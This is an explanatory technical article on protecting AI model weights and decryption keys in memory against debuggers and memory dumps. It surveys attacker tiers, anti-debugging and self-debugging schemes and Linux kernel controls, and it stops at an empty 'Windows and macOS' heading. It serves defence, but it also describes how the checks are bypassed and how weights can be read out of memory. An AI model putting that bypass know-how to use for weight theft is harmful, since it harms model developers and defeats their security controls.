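# Software protections against memory inspection and debugging of running AI models, and their limits

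## Where model weights and keys lie in memory, and who can read them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without its developer's restrictions or monitoring, so developers encrypt weights for storage and transport. But a processor or graphics card (GPU) can ordinarily calculate only with plaintext (unencrypted data), so a running model's weights are unencrypted somewhere in memory. Software protections against memory inspection and debugging are meant to prevent people and programs from reading these plaintext weights or the key that decrypts the stored copy. The protections must address debuggers, which can pause another program and read or change its memory, and memory dumps, which are saved copies of a program's or machine's memory that an attacker can study later.

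*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run stolen weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

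### From encrypted file to answer

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each of a model's tensors, which are its weight matrices, with a separate random key. A master key encrypts these tensor keys, which are then stored in the same file. The header, which lists the tensors' names and shapes, stays readable so that existing software can locate the tensors, and a digital signature lets software detect changes to it. The file is useless without the master key, and its designers consider it safe to post on a public website.

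When someone starts the model, a loading program reads the header, verifies the signature and checks whether the machine meets conditions written into the file. It then contacts a key broker, a remote server that releases the key only if its own conditions are met. The loader uses that key to unwrap the tensor keys and then decrypts the tensors, which leaves both the keys and the weights in main memory as plaintext.

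The serving program next copies the weights over the connection between processor and GPU into HBM, the high-bandwidth memory on a data-centre card. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that this happens once, at startup. The weights then stay in HBM for as long as the service runs. The GPU reads them, without altering them, on every pass through the model, and each pass produces one token of the answer. The file on disk remains encrypted throughout.

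The decrypted weights can also remain in main memory after passing through it on their way to the GPU, and so can the key. A program that has finished with a block of memory normally marks it as free without erasing it, so the old contents stay there until something overwrites them.

*FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models on mobile devices, is built around the fact that a phone cannot always spare the memory to keep weights loaded. For each inference, the phone may have to allocate memory, read the encrypted weights from storage and decrypt them before the model can process the prompt. A phone that works this way needs its key for every inference, while a server can discard its key after startup.

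Zhu and colleagues explicitly limit their protection to an adversary who has the whole file and every tool to study it, but not the keys. They leave the protection of the key broker to others. This scope is reasonable for a file format, but it does not address what happens on the machine that has legitimately received the key.

### Why the GPU needs plaintext

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. Ordinary encryption doesn't preserve this arithmetic, so if a GPU multiplied an input by an encrypted weight, decrypting the product would give noise. The weights therefore have to be readable when the GPU uses them. Every pass uses them, so decrypting them each time would slow each pass. Jain and colleagues give this as the reason even GPUs with hardware isolation leave the contents of HBM unencrypted.

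Fully homomorphic encryption is an exception. It is a family of ciphers that let a computer add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted. It is getting faster. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) used several GPUs to process a prompt for Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in 43 seconds, which they say was the first such run. They used compression to cut the memory required about a hundredfold from 112 terabytes. But they encrypt the user's query, not the weights. The server holds the weights in plaintext, so the method protects the customer from the provider but does not protect the weights. Zhu and colleagues cite several minutes per pass for what they call fully encrypted inference on a model of only about 100 million parameters, and they judge it impractical at scale.

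### Sixteen gigabytes and thirty-two bytes

The weights of a model with eight billion parameters take up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, half a billion times less, so a defender has different options for protecting the weights and the key.

A program can hold a 32-byte key in the processor's registers (its few internal storage slots) for the seconds that decryption takes, then overwrite it. It can also leave the key in a separate chip and have that chip do the decrypting. Neither method works for 16 GB of weights, which must stay in a large region of memory the whole time the model is running because the GPU reads them on every pass.

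Once an attacker has found the weights or the key in memory, the weights are harder to steal because they are much larger. Copying 16 GB out of a building over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 21 minutes. RAND considered the size of frontier models, which had reached terabytes by 2024, an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to notice or prevent. A key is short enough to write on a slip of paper, and if the encrypted weights are on a public website, anyone with the key can decrypt them.

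Hiding the key perfectly solves only part of the problem, because an attacker who can read HBM after startup does not need the key.

### Processes, pages and the layers beneath them

Whether someone can read a piece of memory depends on which part of the machine they control. A process is a running program together with its memory. It uses virtual memory, a private range of addresses that the processor translates into locations in the physical memory chips. The processor does this in small blocks called pages, commonly 4,096 bytes each. The 16 GB of weights fill nearly four million pages, and the key takes up less than a hundredth of one.

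The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes the translation tables. One process cannot normally read another's memory because its own tables contain no entries for that memory. This restriction does not apply to the kernel. Debuggers need to read other processes' memory, so the kernel also lets a process request such access and decides whether to grant it.

On a rented server, a hypervisor usually divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and keeps a second set of translation tables beneath theirs. The hypervisor assigns each virtual machine the memory that its kernel treats as physical memory, and can read all of it without running anything inside the virtual machine. Engineers use the term virtual machine introspection for reading memory this way and interpreting its contents.

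A network card or GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without the processor copying the data. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely, and some of these controllers can also access main memory.

| Position | What it can read by default | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Another process of the same user | The user's other processes, where the kernel permits debugging between them | Kernel permission checks; settings by which a process refuses inspection |
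| The administrator | Every process on the system; on many systems he can also load code into the kernel | Kernel restrictions that bind administrators too |
| The kernel | All main memory of its machine or virtual machine; GPU memory through the driver | Isolation by the hypervisor or the hardware |
| The hypervisor | All memory of every virtual machine above it | Hardware isolation that excludes the hypervisor |
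| A device or management controller | Main memory by DMA; in some clusters, the memory of neighbouring GPUs | Hardware that restricts which addresses a device may reach |
| A person at the hardware | Data on the connection between processor and GPU; the memory chips themselves | Encryption of the connection and of memory; locks, guards and seals |

The order matters to software protection because a program can learn about its surroundings only through the layers beneath it. An anti-debugging check, which is code that detects, blocks or misleads a debugger, runs inside the process. It can be quite effective against the first row of the table, but someone who controls the kernel also controls the answers the check receives.

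### Three places where a model runs

The same model meets different attackers depending on whose machine it runs on.

When an app runs a model on a user's own device, the attacker is the user or whoever has the phone in hand. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* tells developers how to encrypt the model as they build the app, after which the app loads it like any other model. Packt's *Encrypting Core ML models*, part of a programming guide for iOS 14, describes what happens on the phone: the app downloads the key from Apple's servers, decrypts the local file and loads the result into memory. Packt presents loading into memory as the way to avoid storing the model insecurely, which is right against someone who copies the app's files. But the phone's owner can try to read the decrypted model from memory. He may first have to break the phone maker's lock on the kernel, but he can try as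 often as he likes, unobserved. In Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, a separate trusted component derives the key and passes it to a system service, which decrypts the model and hands it to the accelerator chips. The app no longer does the decrypting, but the accelerators still need readable weights.

When a model runs on a customer's server, the attacker to guard against is anyone who administers the customer's machines. A bank or hospital may want to run a proprietary model on its own premises to keep its data there, while the model's developer wants to keep the weights secret. NVIDIA names theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers in this arrangement. To prevent it, NVIDIA offers confidential computing, which runs the workload in hardware-isolated memory that the host's operator cannot read. In its design, the model arrives encrypted, and a key service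 releases the key only after attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what code and configuration it is running. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that protect weights on customers' premises this way.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* trusts the platform operator to keep the machine running, but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. It claims protection against threats that include a host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory and standard debugging tools being attached to the workload. It does not claim protection against physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through timing, power use and the like. The exclusion of physical attacks is a problem on a customer's premises, where the customer controls physical access to the machine.

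Who can read weights and keys in a data centre depends partly on who owns it. If the model's developer owns it, an attacker must either be an employee or come in over the network. The experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. If the developer rents space, the data centre's owner and other tenants are also potential attackers. Jain and colleagues assume that the developer can trust its own virtual machine and the software in it, and describe three attackers outside it: another tenant or host that reaches the GPU's memory over a shared network or through a modified driver, someone else's GPU on the same high-speed interconnect, and a person who plugs a recording device into the server. None of them has to break into the serving program, so a debugger check inside that program would not detect them.

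### How strong the attacker is

RAND's 2024 report sorted attacks into five operational capacities by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces and still uses these definitions. Each figure is roughly the upper end of its category, and each category includes the abilities of those below it.

| Capacity | People | Time and budget | Infrastructure and access |
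|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own tools; no access to the target |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has significant access |
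| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

On this scale, a determined attacker is one at OC3 or above, meaning a team that can spend months on a single target or an employee who already has access. This cutoff is a matter of judgement, but attackers below it mostly move on when easy methods fail. RAND also defined five security levels to match the capacities. Its newer proposal for purpose-built facilities, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), focuses on defending against the most advanced states.

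The headcounts are probably out of date. An earlier RAND study found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant help with offensive cyber tasks, but Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive skills much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. One person with a small budget can presumably attempt more now than the 2024 definition of an amateur suggests.

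The capacities measure an attacker's people, money and prior access to an organisation, but not their level of access to the machine, which often matters more for software protection. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, use the established term man-at-the-end attacker for someone who has full control over the system on which the protected program runs. Such an attacker can use debuggers, emulators, a modified operating system, and instrumentation, which means inserting code into a running program to observe its function calls and data. A student taking apart an app on her own phone has an amateur's budget, but once she controls the phone's kernel, she has a level of access that a criminal group attacking a data centre might need months to gain.

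### Preventing access or raising its cost

Some defences aim to prevent access. Encryption keeps a file unreadable to anyone without the key, and the kernel keeps other ordinary users' programs from reading a process's memory. As long as its assumptions hold, such a defence works no matter how long an attacker tries, but it fails completely if the attacker gains a kind of access that the assumptions didn't cover.

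The other aim is to make attacks take more time and resources. De Sutter and colleagues think today's practical protections cannot stop a man-at-the-end attacker who has enough of both. In their view, the sensible goal is to make his return on investment negative by delaying him and limiting how widely he can exploit what he finds. Jain and colleagues likewise describe their scrambling of GPU memory as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It is hard to know how much a measure hinders an attacker, and De Sutter and colleagues found no generally accepted way to measure the strength of a software protection.

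The balance between an attacker's effort and reward also favours the defender less for model weights than for most software. A games publisher may be content if copy protection lasts through the first months of sales, and a model developer gains similarly from delay, since newer models make older weights less valuable. But the attacker needs to succeed only once, on one machine, to get a copy that runs anywhere, and on RAND's 2024 figures that copy could replace a training run of $78 million or more. An obstacle that takes a few weeks of skilled work to overcome would stop a hobbyist, but would be a very small expense for an OC4 operation.

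## How a program detects and blocks a debugger

A debugger has to ask the kernel for access to another program, and the program under attack can look for signs of that access. On Linux, the debugger uses ptrace, a system call (a request from a process to the kernel). *Mitigating Debugger-based Attacks to Java Applications with Self-debugging* (Pizzolotto, Berlato and Ceccato, 2024) describes how the debugger attaches to a process and becomes its tracer. It can then stop the process, inspect it and let it run on to a breakpoint, a place in the code where the process will stop again. The Linux kernel allows each thread (one strand of execution within a process) only one tracer at a time. *Resilient Self-Debugging Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) states that all major operating systems allow only one debugger per process.

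On Android, a Java debugger can also connect to the runtime that executes an app's Java code, whereas ptrace works on native code, which developers compile for the processor. *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild*, the security company Quarkslab's summary of a 2025 academic survey, explains that by default a Java debugger can connect only to apps marked as debuggable, and that released apps should not be marked this way.

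A thief with a debugger can steal an encrypted model without breaking the encryption. The thief lets the program obtain its key, then immediately pauses the program and copies the key from memory.

### Checking for a debugger

| Defence | What it checks | Where the answer comes from | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System query | Whether a debugger has attached | The kernel or the language runtime | Anyone who can edit the program or intercept its calls; whoever controls the kernel |
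| Timing check | How long a stretch of code takes | The system clock | Anyone who can intercept the clock call; whoever controls the kernel or hypervisor |
| Code check | Whether the program's instructions have changed | The program's own reading of its memory | Anyone who can edit the comparison |
| Search for instrumentation | Known libraries, ports and byte patterns | The kernel's records and the program's memory | Anyone who can rename or hide the traces |
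| Occupied debugger slot | Nothing: it prevents a second debugger from attaching | The kernel, which enforces the limit | Anyone who can remove the first debugger without breaking the program; whoever controls the kernel |

The simplest way for a program to detect a debugger is to query the operating system. The Linux kernel keeps a status file for every process, and its TracerPid field is zero unless another process is tracing that one. Windows provides the function IsDebuggerPresent, and Android provides isDebuggerConnected for Java debuggers. For iOS, *SoK* (Steinböck, Troost and colleagues, 2025) lists the sysctl call, which a program can use to find out whether it is being traced, and getppid, which returns the number of the process that started the app. That number should be 1, for the system's launcher, so any other number suggests that something else started the app.

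Calls to these well-known functions are easy to find in a program. An attacker can edit the program to skip the call, or intercept it and return a false answer. Abrath and colleagues note that popular debuggers have plug-ins for this.

Researchers who study protected apps have to get past the same checks. Steinböck and colleagues intercepted system calls and changed some of the results to hide from apps that the phones were modified. Some apps avoid such interception by entering the kernel directly with a processor instruction instead of calling the usual library function, so the researchers searched for that instruction and intercepted it too. In *ARAP*, Suo, Xue and colleagues (2024) worked at a lower layer, running apps on real phones with a modified version of Android that let them record the apps' system calls without setting off the checks.

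A program can use one check to guard another, but then the guard needs protection too. Pizzolotto and colleagues discuss an Android design that at first checked for a debugger in Java code, which an attacker could easily patch. Its designers added a native module to verify the Java code, then acknowledged that an attacker could replace the entire module. This is possible because the module only detects debuggers and does no work that the app needs.

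A timing check detects a debugger by reading the clock before and after a stretch of code, since someone stepping through instructions by hand takes far longer than the processor would. Pizzolotto and colleagues include one in their tool as the light option, with very low impact on performance. But the check misses a debugger that stops the program outside the timed code.

Debuggers usually set a breakpoint by overwriting an instruction with one that raises an exception. A code check detects this change by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program's code in memory and comparing it with the expected value. It can also detect that an attacker has patched out another check. It cannot detect a debugger that only attaches and reads memory, because reading doesn't change the code, and reading may be all an attacker needs to steal model weights.

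Frida and Xposed are the two main instrumentation frameworks on Android. Frida injects a library into a running app and opens a socket or network port that the analyst uses to control it. Xposed alters the process from which Android starts every app, so all apps inherit Xposed's code. Both leave traces. For example, Frida's library appears in the kernel's list of the app's memory regions and contains recognisable byte sequences.

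A search for such traces finds only those its developers knew about, and many developers don't keep it up to date. Steinböck and colleagues found that 24.7% of the Android apps in their sample still looked for Cydia Substrate, a framework that hasn't been actively developed on Android since 2013. iOS apps look for jailbreaks, tools that remove Apple's restrictions from a phone. None in the sample looked by name for a jailbreak made for iOS 15 or later, although iOS 15 came out in 2021. Many did check for more general signs, such as a third-party app store.

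Checks that run inside the program stop when the program stops. If a debugger attaches after the model has loaded and halts every thread, the attacker can copy the memory before the checks resume.

### Responses and false alarms

Pizzolotto and colleagues point out that detection tools generally leave developers to program the response to a debugger. According to Quarkslab, apps commonly refuse to run, crash deliberately, alert a server, or return wrong results to mislead the analyst.

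A program that holds a model's decryption key can also overwrite the key when it detects a debugger. If it detects the debugger before fetching the key, the attacker gets only an encrypted file. Once the decrypted weights are in memory, the program would have to erase gigabytes of weights as well as the key.

If the program alerts a server, a machine outside the attacker's control can respond, for example by refusing to issue another key. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, argue that a defender facing a man-at-the-end attacker can rely only on protections inside the software and on remote servers. The attacker can still block the alert before it leaves his device. A server can therefore require evidence before it releases anything, such as evidence from Google's Play Integrity service, which assesses the state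 of an app and its device.

*AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) studied 6,281 apps that call Play Integrity. Most calls came from third-party packages, and most apps followed Google's recommendation to combine the service with other defences. Steinböck and colleagues found Play Integrity code in 9.3% of their Android apps but saw no app call it during test runs of up to a minute. They suggest that developers either never finished integrating it or use it only in particular situations.

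False alarms do more harm when a program responds strongly to them. Quarkslab warns that a timing threshold that suits a fast phone can flag a slow one. Some other signals are weak evidence of an attack. For example, 61.9% of the Android apps that Steinböck and colleagues studied check whether the phone's developer settings are on, but many honest programmers turn them on too. If a check wrongly fires once in 10,000 launches, an app opened a million times a day will block a hundred legitimate launches daily. On a server, an unnecessary exit interrupts every user of the model and forces the operator to load and decrypt the weights again. Developers therefore have a reason to choose mild responses, such as logging the event, which do little to stop someone who is already copying memory.

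### Occupying the debugger slot

A program can avoid late detection by preventing other debuggers from attaching. The kernel allows only one debugger, or tracer, per process at a time, so the program arranges for another process to take that role. At startup, it can ask the kernel to make its parent process the tracer, or it can start a child process that attaches to it. The kernel then rejects any later debugger, even when the program isn't running a check.

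Pizzolotto and colleagues describe an Android scheme in which an app's child process does nothing except trace its parent. The child is the weak point because an attacker can kill it, and the app keeps running with no tracer attached, so a debugger can take its place.

Self-debugging addresses this by moving some of the program's work into the companion process. Abrath and colleagues published the design in 2016, in *Tightly-coupled Self-debugging Software Protection*, and tested a prototype on three complex Android programs. The developer marks sensitive pieces of source code. A tool then rewrites the compiled program, moving those pieces into the companion and replacing each with a breakpoint instruction.

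Just before the running program reaches such a breakpoint, it stores a number identifying the missing piece of code. At the breakpoint, the kernel stops the program and notifies its tracer, the companion. The companion looks up the number in a table and runs the corresponding code, reading and writing the program's memory where necessary. It then updates the program's registers and lets it continue. If an attacker has detached the companion, nothing handles the breakpoint and the program fails. Nagravision, a company that protects pay television, took over the technology, which was in use on millions of devices by 2020.

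### What the penetration testers found

Professional penetration testers attacked the 2016 design during ASPIRE, a European research project on software protection. They tried several tools for tracing or debugging the protected application directly. The tools all failed, but the testers had more success bypassing the protection.

No debugger was attached to the companion, so an attacker could attach one, watch the relocated code run, and use the companion's privileges to read the main program. Abrath and colleagues concluded that this attack would completely bypass the protection with little analysis.

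The breakpoints were also easy to find with a simple search of the program file, and the lookup table showed where each one led. In the public challenge, an amateur used this kind of analysis to undo the protection by hand. The professional testers avoided the relocated code instead. They were attacking a library, a collection of functions for other programs to call, so they could call its functions in any order and look for routes that needed little or none of the relocated code. This suggests that the code a developer moves out of a protected model loader should include steps the program needs to obtain the key.

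### The reciprocal design

In the 2020 version, each process debugs the other, so both debugger slots are full. At any moment, one process runs application code while the other waits. When the running process triggers a switch, the waiting one puts it into the waiting state and then takes over the application code. Each process also sets a kernel option that kills it if its debugger exits, so killing either one ends both.

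The new design hides the switches better. It replaces breakpoints with ordinary-looking instructions that deliberately access forbidden memory. The kernel reports a fault to the waiting process, which uses the disguised address to work out where to continue. An attacker has no central table to find. Genuine bugs cause the same kind of fault, so the waiting process compares the faulting instruction with a list of the deliberate ones and treats anything else as a real error.

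Two processes that debug each other can easily deadlock. The kernel stops a traced process whenever a signal (a short notification from the kernel or another process) arrives, and only its debugger can restart it. If signals stop both processes at about the same time, each waits for the other forever. This happens even at an ordinary shutdown, when the system sends every process a request to terminate. Abrath and colleagues solved most cases by making the waiting process hold back incoming signals until it resumes application code. But Linux has one stop signal that no process can hold back, and it still causes a deadlock if it reaches the waiting process. They suggest that this could count as extra protection, since attackers use that signal, but on a model server it could also hang the service by accident.

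They measured the cost of individual operations on an ARM development board running Linux, not on an Android phone:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting the protection | 16 ms |
| One memory read by relocated code | 4.4 µs |
| One memory write by relocated code | 4.8 µs |
| One switch with the old breakpoint method | 7.9 ms |
| One switch with a deliberate memory fault | 0.060–0.065 ms |

They give no overall slowdown, because that depends on which code the developer moves and how often it runs. Relocated code that fetches a 32-byte key from the main program needs two switches and eight four-byte reads, which take less than 0.2 ms in total. Reading 1 GB of weights the same way would take about 18 minutes. Self-debugging is therefore practical for the code that handles a key, but not for the calculations on the weights.

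To test security, Abrath and colleagues protected the compression program bzip2 and analysed it with Binary Ninja, a tool that reconstructs a program's instructions and estimates the values they use. They made six versions, with 3 to 15 relocated pieces each. They report that the tool found the telltale address for roughly a third of the deliberate faults, with the share ranging from 19% to 36% across the six versions. In the version with 15 relocated pieces, the tool recognised only 4 of them as code. They added no other obfuscation, so a commercial product might hide more. But the tool's analysis did not target deliberate faults, and an attacker could write one that does.

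They also confirmed that an outside debugger could no longer attach to either process in the normal way. An attacker who first edits the program file to disable the kernel option can still attach until the program reaches its next deliberate fault. Abrath and colleagues regard this as a limited success, since the attacker has to undo the relocation to stay attached. That is fair for someone who wants to study an algorithm at length, but a thief who wants a key or a set of weights needs to read memory only once, so even a short attachment at the right moment could be enough. Developers can shorten the opportunity by placing many switches around the code that uses the key, but the weights stay in memory long after that code has finished.

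The design also doesn't cover emulators, which run the program on simulated hardware, or modified kernels that imitate ptrace or provide an alternative to it. An attempt to run the 2016 version in an emulator failed because the emulator handled ptrace incorrectly, but Abrath and colleagues considered this an engineering problem that could be solved. Their paper doesn't report any test in which outsiders attacked the reciprocal version. Such gaps in testing are common. De Sutter and colleagues surveyed 571 papers and found that only 7 both contributed a new technique and tested countermeasures an adversary might adopt.

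Pizzolotto and colleagues adapted the idea to Java, where the original method of copying the running process is unreliable because the Java runtime has many threads. Programs that serve AI models usually have many threads too, so they probably have the same problem. The researchers' tool translates selected Java functions into C and splits each statement between two separately started processes, one that computes and one that holds the data. The processes disguise their messages using values they exchange through debugger calls, so if one detaches, they can no longer communicate. On 18 open-source Java applications, the protection blocked the most common tasks in both a Java debugger and the GNU debugger, and the researchers considered the slowdown acceptable for desktop software.

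### How many apps use these protections

*A large-scale study on the adoption of anti-debugging and anti-tampering protections* (Berlato and Ceccato, 2020) examined 14,173 Android apps from 2015 and 23,610 from 2019, taken from Google's app store. It found that 59% had neither anti-debugging nor anti-tampering protection (code that detects changes to the app). Half of the rest had only one protection. Developers chose Java over native protections by 99 to 1, although Java code is easier to read and patch. Apps from 2019 had more protections than those from 2015.

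Newer counts are much higher. Steinböck and colleagues examined 2,646 popular apps that exist for both Android and iOS, and found some form of debugger detection in 94.0% of the Android versions. They found it in about 20% of the iOS versions by searching the apps' code. Suo and colleagues studied 117,171 Android apps from 2016 to 2023 and found at least one of five kinds of protection against runtime analysis in 99.6% of the benign apps, though these include checks for emulators and modified phones.

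Much of the increase probably comes from what the researchers counted. Steinböck and colleagues traced most of the Android protections to third-party libraries. Google's mobile services library was in 96.3% of the apps, and its debugger detection was in 76%. A developer who includes that library for maps or sign-in gets a debugger check without deciding to protect anything, and the check may be unrelated to the data they want to keep secret.

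Dedicated protection products are far rarer. The survey that Quarkslab summarises searched 2.45 million Android apps for 28 such products and found one in about 4% of the apps. That figure is probably too low, because the search relied on known signatures, and it also includes products that mainly disguise code. Heavier protection does hinder automated tools. When Steinböck and colleagues ran their analyser on 15 security-sensitive apps that combined several commercial techniques, it completed the part that required running the app for only four of them.

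## Operating-system controls on memory reads and dumps

Unlike a program's own checks, the kernel keeps running when a debugger stops the program, and it can block one process from reading another's memory. But the kernel also copies memory, for example when a program crashes or the machine runs short of RAM, and those copies can contain weights or keys.

### How memory leaves a process

On Linux, a thief can read a process's memory without a debugger. The kernel presents each process's memory as a special file, and a separate system call copies memory directly from one process to another. According to the Linux manual pages *proc_pid_mem(5)* and *process_vm_readv(2)*, both routes require the same permission as attaching a debugger. A kernel restriction on debugging therefore covers them too. But someone who uses these routes never becomes the process's tracer, so a program that checks for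 a tracer won't detect them.

Copies of a process's memory can also end up on disk and outlast the process. When a program crashes, the kernel can save its memory in a core dump for developers to study. When memory runs short, the kernel moves pages to swap, a reserved area on disk. Hibernation writes the machine's memory to disk before the power goes off, and a hypervisor can take a snapshot of a virtual machine's entire memory.

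### Who may read another process

Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes how the kernel decides whether one process may read another's memory. A process may always read its own. To read another's, it must run under the same user and group IDs or hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE, one of the capabilities that make up an administrator's powers in Linux. If the target is not "dumpable", the kernel then refuses any reader without that capability. Finally, any of the kernel's security modules can still deny access.

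A program can mark itself as not dumpable. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026) explains that the kernel then produces no core dump if the program crashes, and prevents ordinary debuggers from attaching to it. An administrator who holds the capability can still attach a debugger. When a process switches to a different user ID, the kernel resets the mark to a system-wide value, which is "not dumpable" unless an administrator has changed it. A model server that starts with administrator rights and then gives them up should therefore set the mark afterwards.

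Yama, a Linux security module, restricts debugging across the whole system, so it also protects programs whose developers did not mark them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* explains that an attacker who breaks into one application, such as a chat program, could otherwise read passwords and keys from the user's other running programs. Yama has four modes, and mode 0 adds nothing to the ordinary rules. In mode 1, the default, a process without the capability can debug only its own descendants, unless the target names another process as its debugger. Mode 2 allows only processes with the capability to debug others. Mode 3 blocks all debugging, and an administrator cannot switch to another mode while the system is running.

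Mode 3 also blocks the companion process that self-debugging depends on, so an operator cannot use both. On a server whose settings the model's developer controls, mode 3 is the simpler choice because it blocks other debuggers without any change to the program. On a customer's machine or a user's phone, someone else chooses the mode, but the developer can still include self-debugging in the program.

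Sandboxing can weaken Yama by accident. Linux programs often isolate themselves in a user namespace, which has its own user IDs and capabilities. According to the ptrace page of Linux man-pages, a process outside the namespace holds every capability inside it if it has the same user ID as the namespace's creator. Yama's modes 1 and 2 then no longer stop that process from reading the sandboxed program's memory. A developer who sandboxes a model server to contain a break-in may therefore expose the server's memory to the same user's other programs.

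### Core dumps

Setting the maximum core dump size to zero prevents dumps that the kernel writes directly to a file. But many Linux systems pass dumps to a separate crash handler, and Linux man-pages' *core(5)* warns that the kernel doesn't enforce the limit in that case. The handler runs with administrator rights and controls what happens to the memory image it receives. A common handler, systemd-coredump, typically stores the image as a compressed file.

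The kernel's default core dump settings are unfavourable to encrypted models. A dump normally includes private memory that a program has allocated for itself and leaves out memory that mirrors a file on disk. It therefore omits the weights if a program maps an unencrypted model file straight into memory, but includes them if the program decrypts the file into newly allocated memory.

A program can exclude chosen memory regions from its core dumps. The Linux Programmer's Manual page *madvise* describes this option as a way to leave out large areas that would be of no use in a dump, and states that it overrides the system's other settings for what to include. Gigabytes of model weights fit that description, and the region that holds the key should be excluded too. The developer can then keep crash reports for fixing the service without including the model in them. A debugger can still read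 the excluded regions in the live process.

Crash handlers can have security flaws too. In May 2025 the security company Qualys (2025) disclosed a flaw in Apport, Ubuntu's handler, and another in systemd-coredump, the default on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 and on Fedora. Both were race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. They let a local attacker read core dumps from programs that run with more privileges than the person who starts them. Galland (2025), in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, rated the severity 4.7 out of 10 and noted that the attack was complex and required permission to create user namespaces. A model server isn't usually a program of that kind, so these flaws would probably not have exposed one, but it is still safest to keep the weights and the key out of core dumps.

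### Swap, hibernation and snapshots

A program can lock memory pages so that the kernel never moves them to swap. The Linux manual page *mlock(2)* lists protecting secrets as one of the two main uses of locking, because a key in swap may remain readable long after the program has erased its copy and exited.

Memory locking is easy to get wrong. The kernel locks whole pages, and a single unlock cancels all earlier locks on the same page. If two parts of a program lock keys on one 4,096-byte page, the first to unlock its key also unlocks the other's, which the kernel can then write to disk. A child process starts with a copy of its parent's memory but doesn't inherit its locks. The madvise manual page describes a separate option that fills a chosen region with zeros in every child.

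Hibernation copies a locked page to disk with the rest of memory. An operator can turn hibernation off or encrypt the disk, but neither step affects virtual machine snapshots, because the hypervisor treats locked pages like any others.

### Memory that the kernel removes from its own map

The Linux kernel normally keeps a direct map, a set of translation tables that let it access all of the machine's physical memory. If an attacker finds a flaw that makes the kernel read from an address of their choice, they can use the direct map to read any process's secrets. Rapoport (2021) proposed the memfd_secret system call to prevent this, with shared servers in mind, where a hostile tenant might exploit such a flaw to read another tenant's memory.

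A program can use memfd_secret to create a memory region mapped only in its own page tables and those of processes that share the region. The kernel removes the pages from its direct map, never swaps them, and prevents hibernation while any such region exists. According to Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)*, an attacker exploiting a kernel flaw would then have to rebuild the missing table entries or start a privileged process and use ptrace. The page does not guarantee complete protection from the kernel. The feature has been enabled by default since Linux 6.5; administrators of earlier versions had to turn it on.

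Sources disagree somewhat about how thoroughly the kernel loses access to secret memory. The manual page states that programs cannot pass pointers to this memory in system calls, because the kernel cannot read it. According to the note that accompanied the feature's original code in the Linux kernel, however, the kernel can still copy data to and from the region while acting for the process that owns it. The note is probably the better guide because it describes the mechanism in more detail. If it is right, an attacker who can make the owning process issue system calls can still get the secret out.

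These drawbacks are small for a 32-byte key, but secret memory suits weights less well. It counts against the limit on locked memory, which an operator would have to raise by gigabytes. The kernel also prevents drivers from using the ordinary functions to prepare secret memory for DMA, so the weights would probably have to pass piece by piece through an ordinary buffer on their way to the GPU.

### Kernel lockdown

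On a traditional Linux system, an administrator can easily gain the kernel's privileges by loading their own module or writing to physical memory. Lockdown, described in the Linux man page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, closes these routes by rejecting modules without a valid signature and blocking direct access to physical memory. It also forbids unencrypted hibernation, among other restrictions.

Lockdown has two modes. Matthew Garrett, who worked for seven years to get the feature into Linux, explains on his blog mjg59 that integrity mode stops administrators from changing the running kernel, while confidentiality mode also stops them from reading secrets in its memory. According to Android's kernel source code, confidentiality mode additionally blocks a file that exposes kernel memory, along with several tracing and profiling tools that could read it. These restrictions matter for model weights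 because the kernel's direct map also covers the memory of ordinary processes.

Garrett advises general-purpose Linux distributions to use only integrity mode, because the stricter confidentiality mode prevents a great deal of legitimate troubleshooting. He leaves confidentiality mode to people with special-purpose systems. A server that only runs a valuable model is a good candidate, but its operators would lose tools they use to diagnose slow performance.

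The manual does not list ptrace among lockdown's restrictions, so an administrator can still debug a model server on a locked-down machine unless Yama is in mode 3. Mode 3 provides little protection without lockdown, because the administrator can load a kernel module that reads the server's memory.

### Windows and macOS

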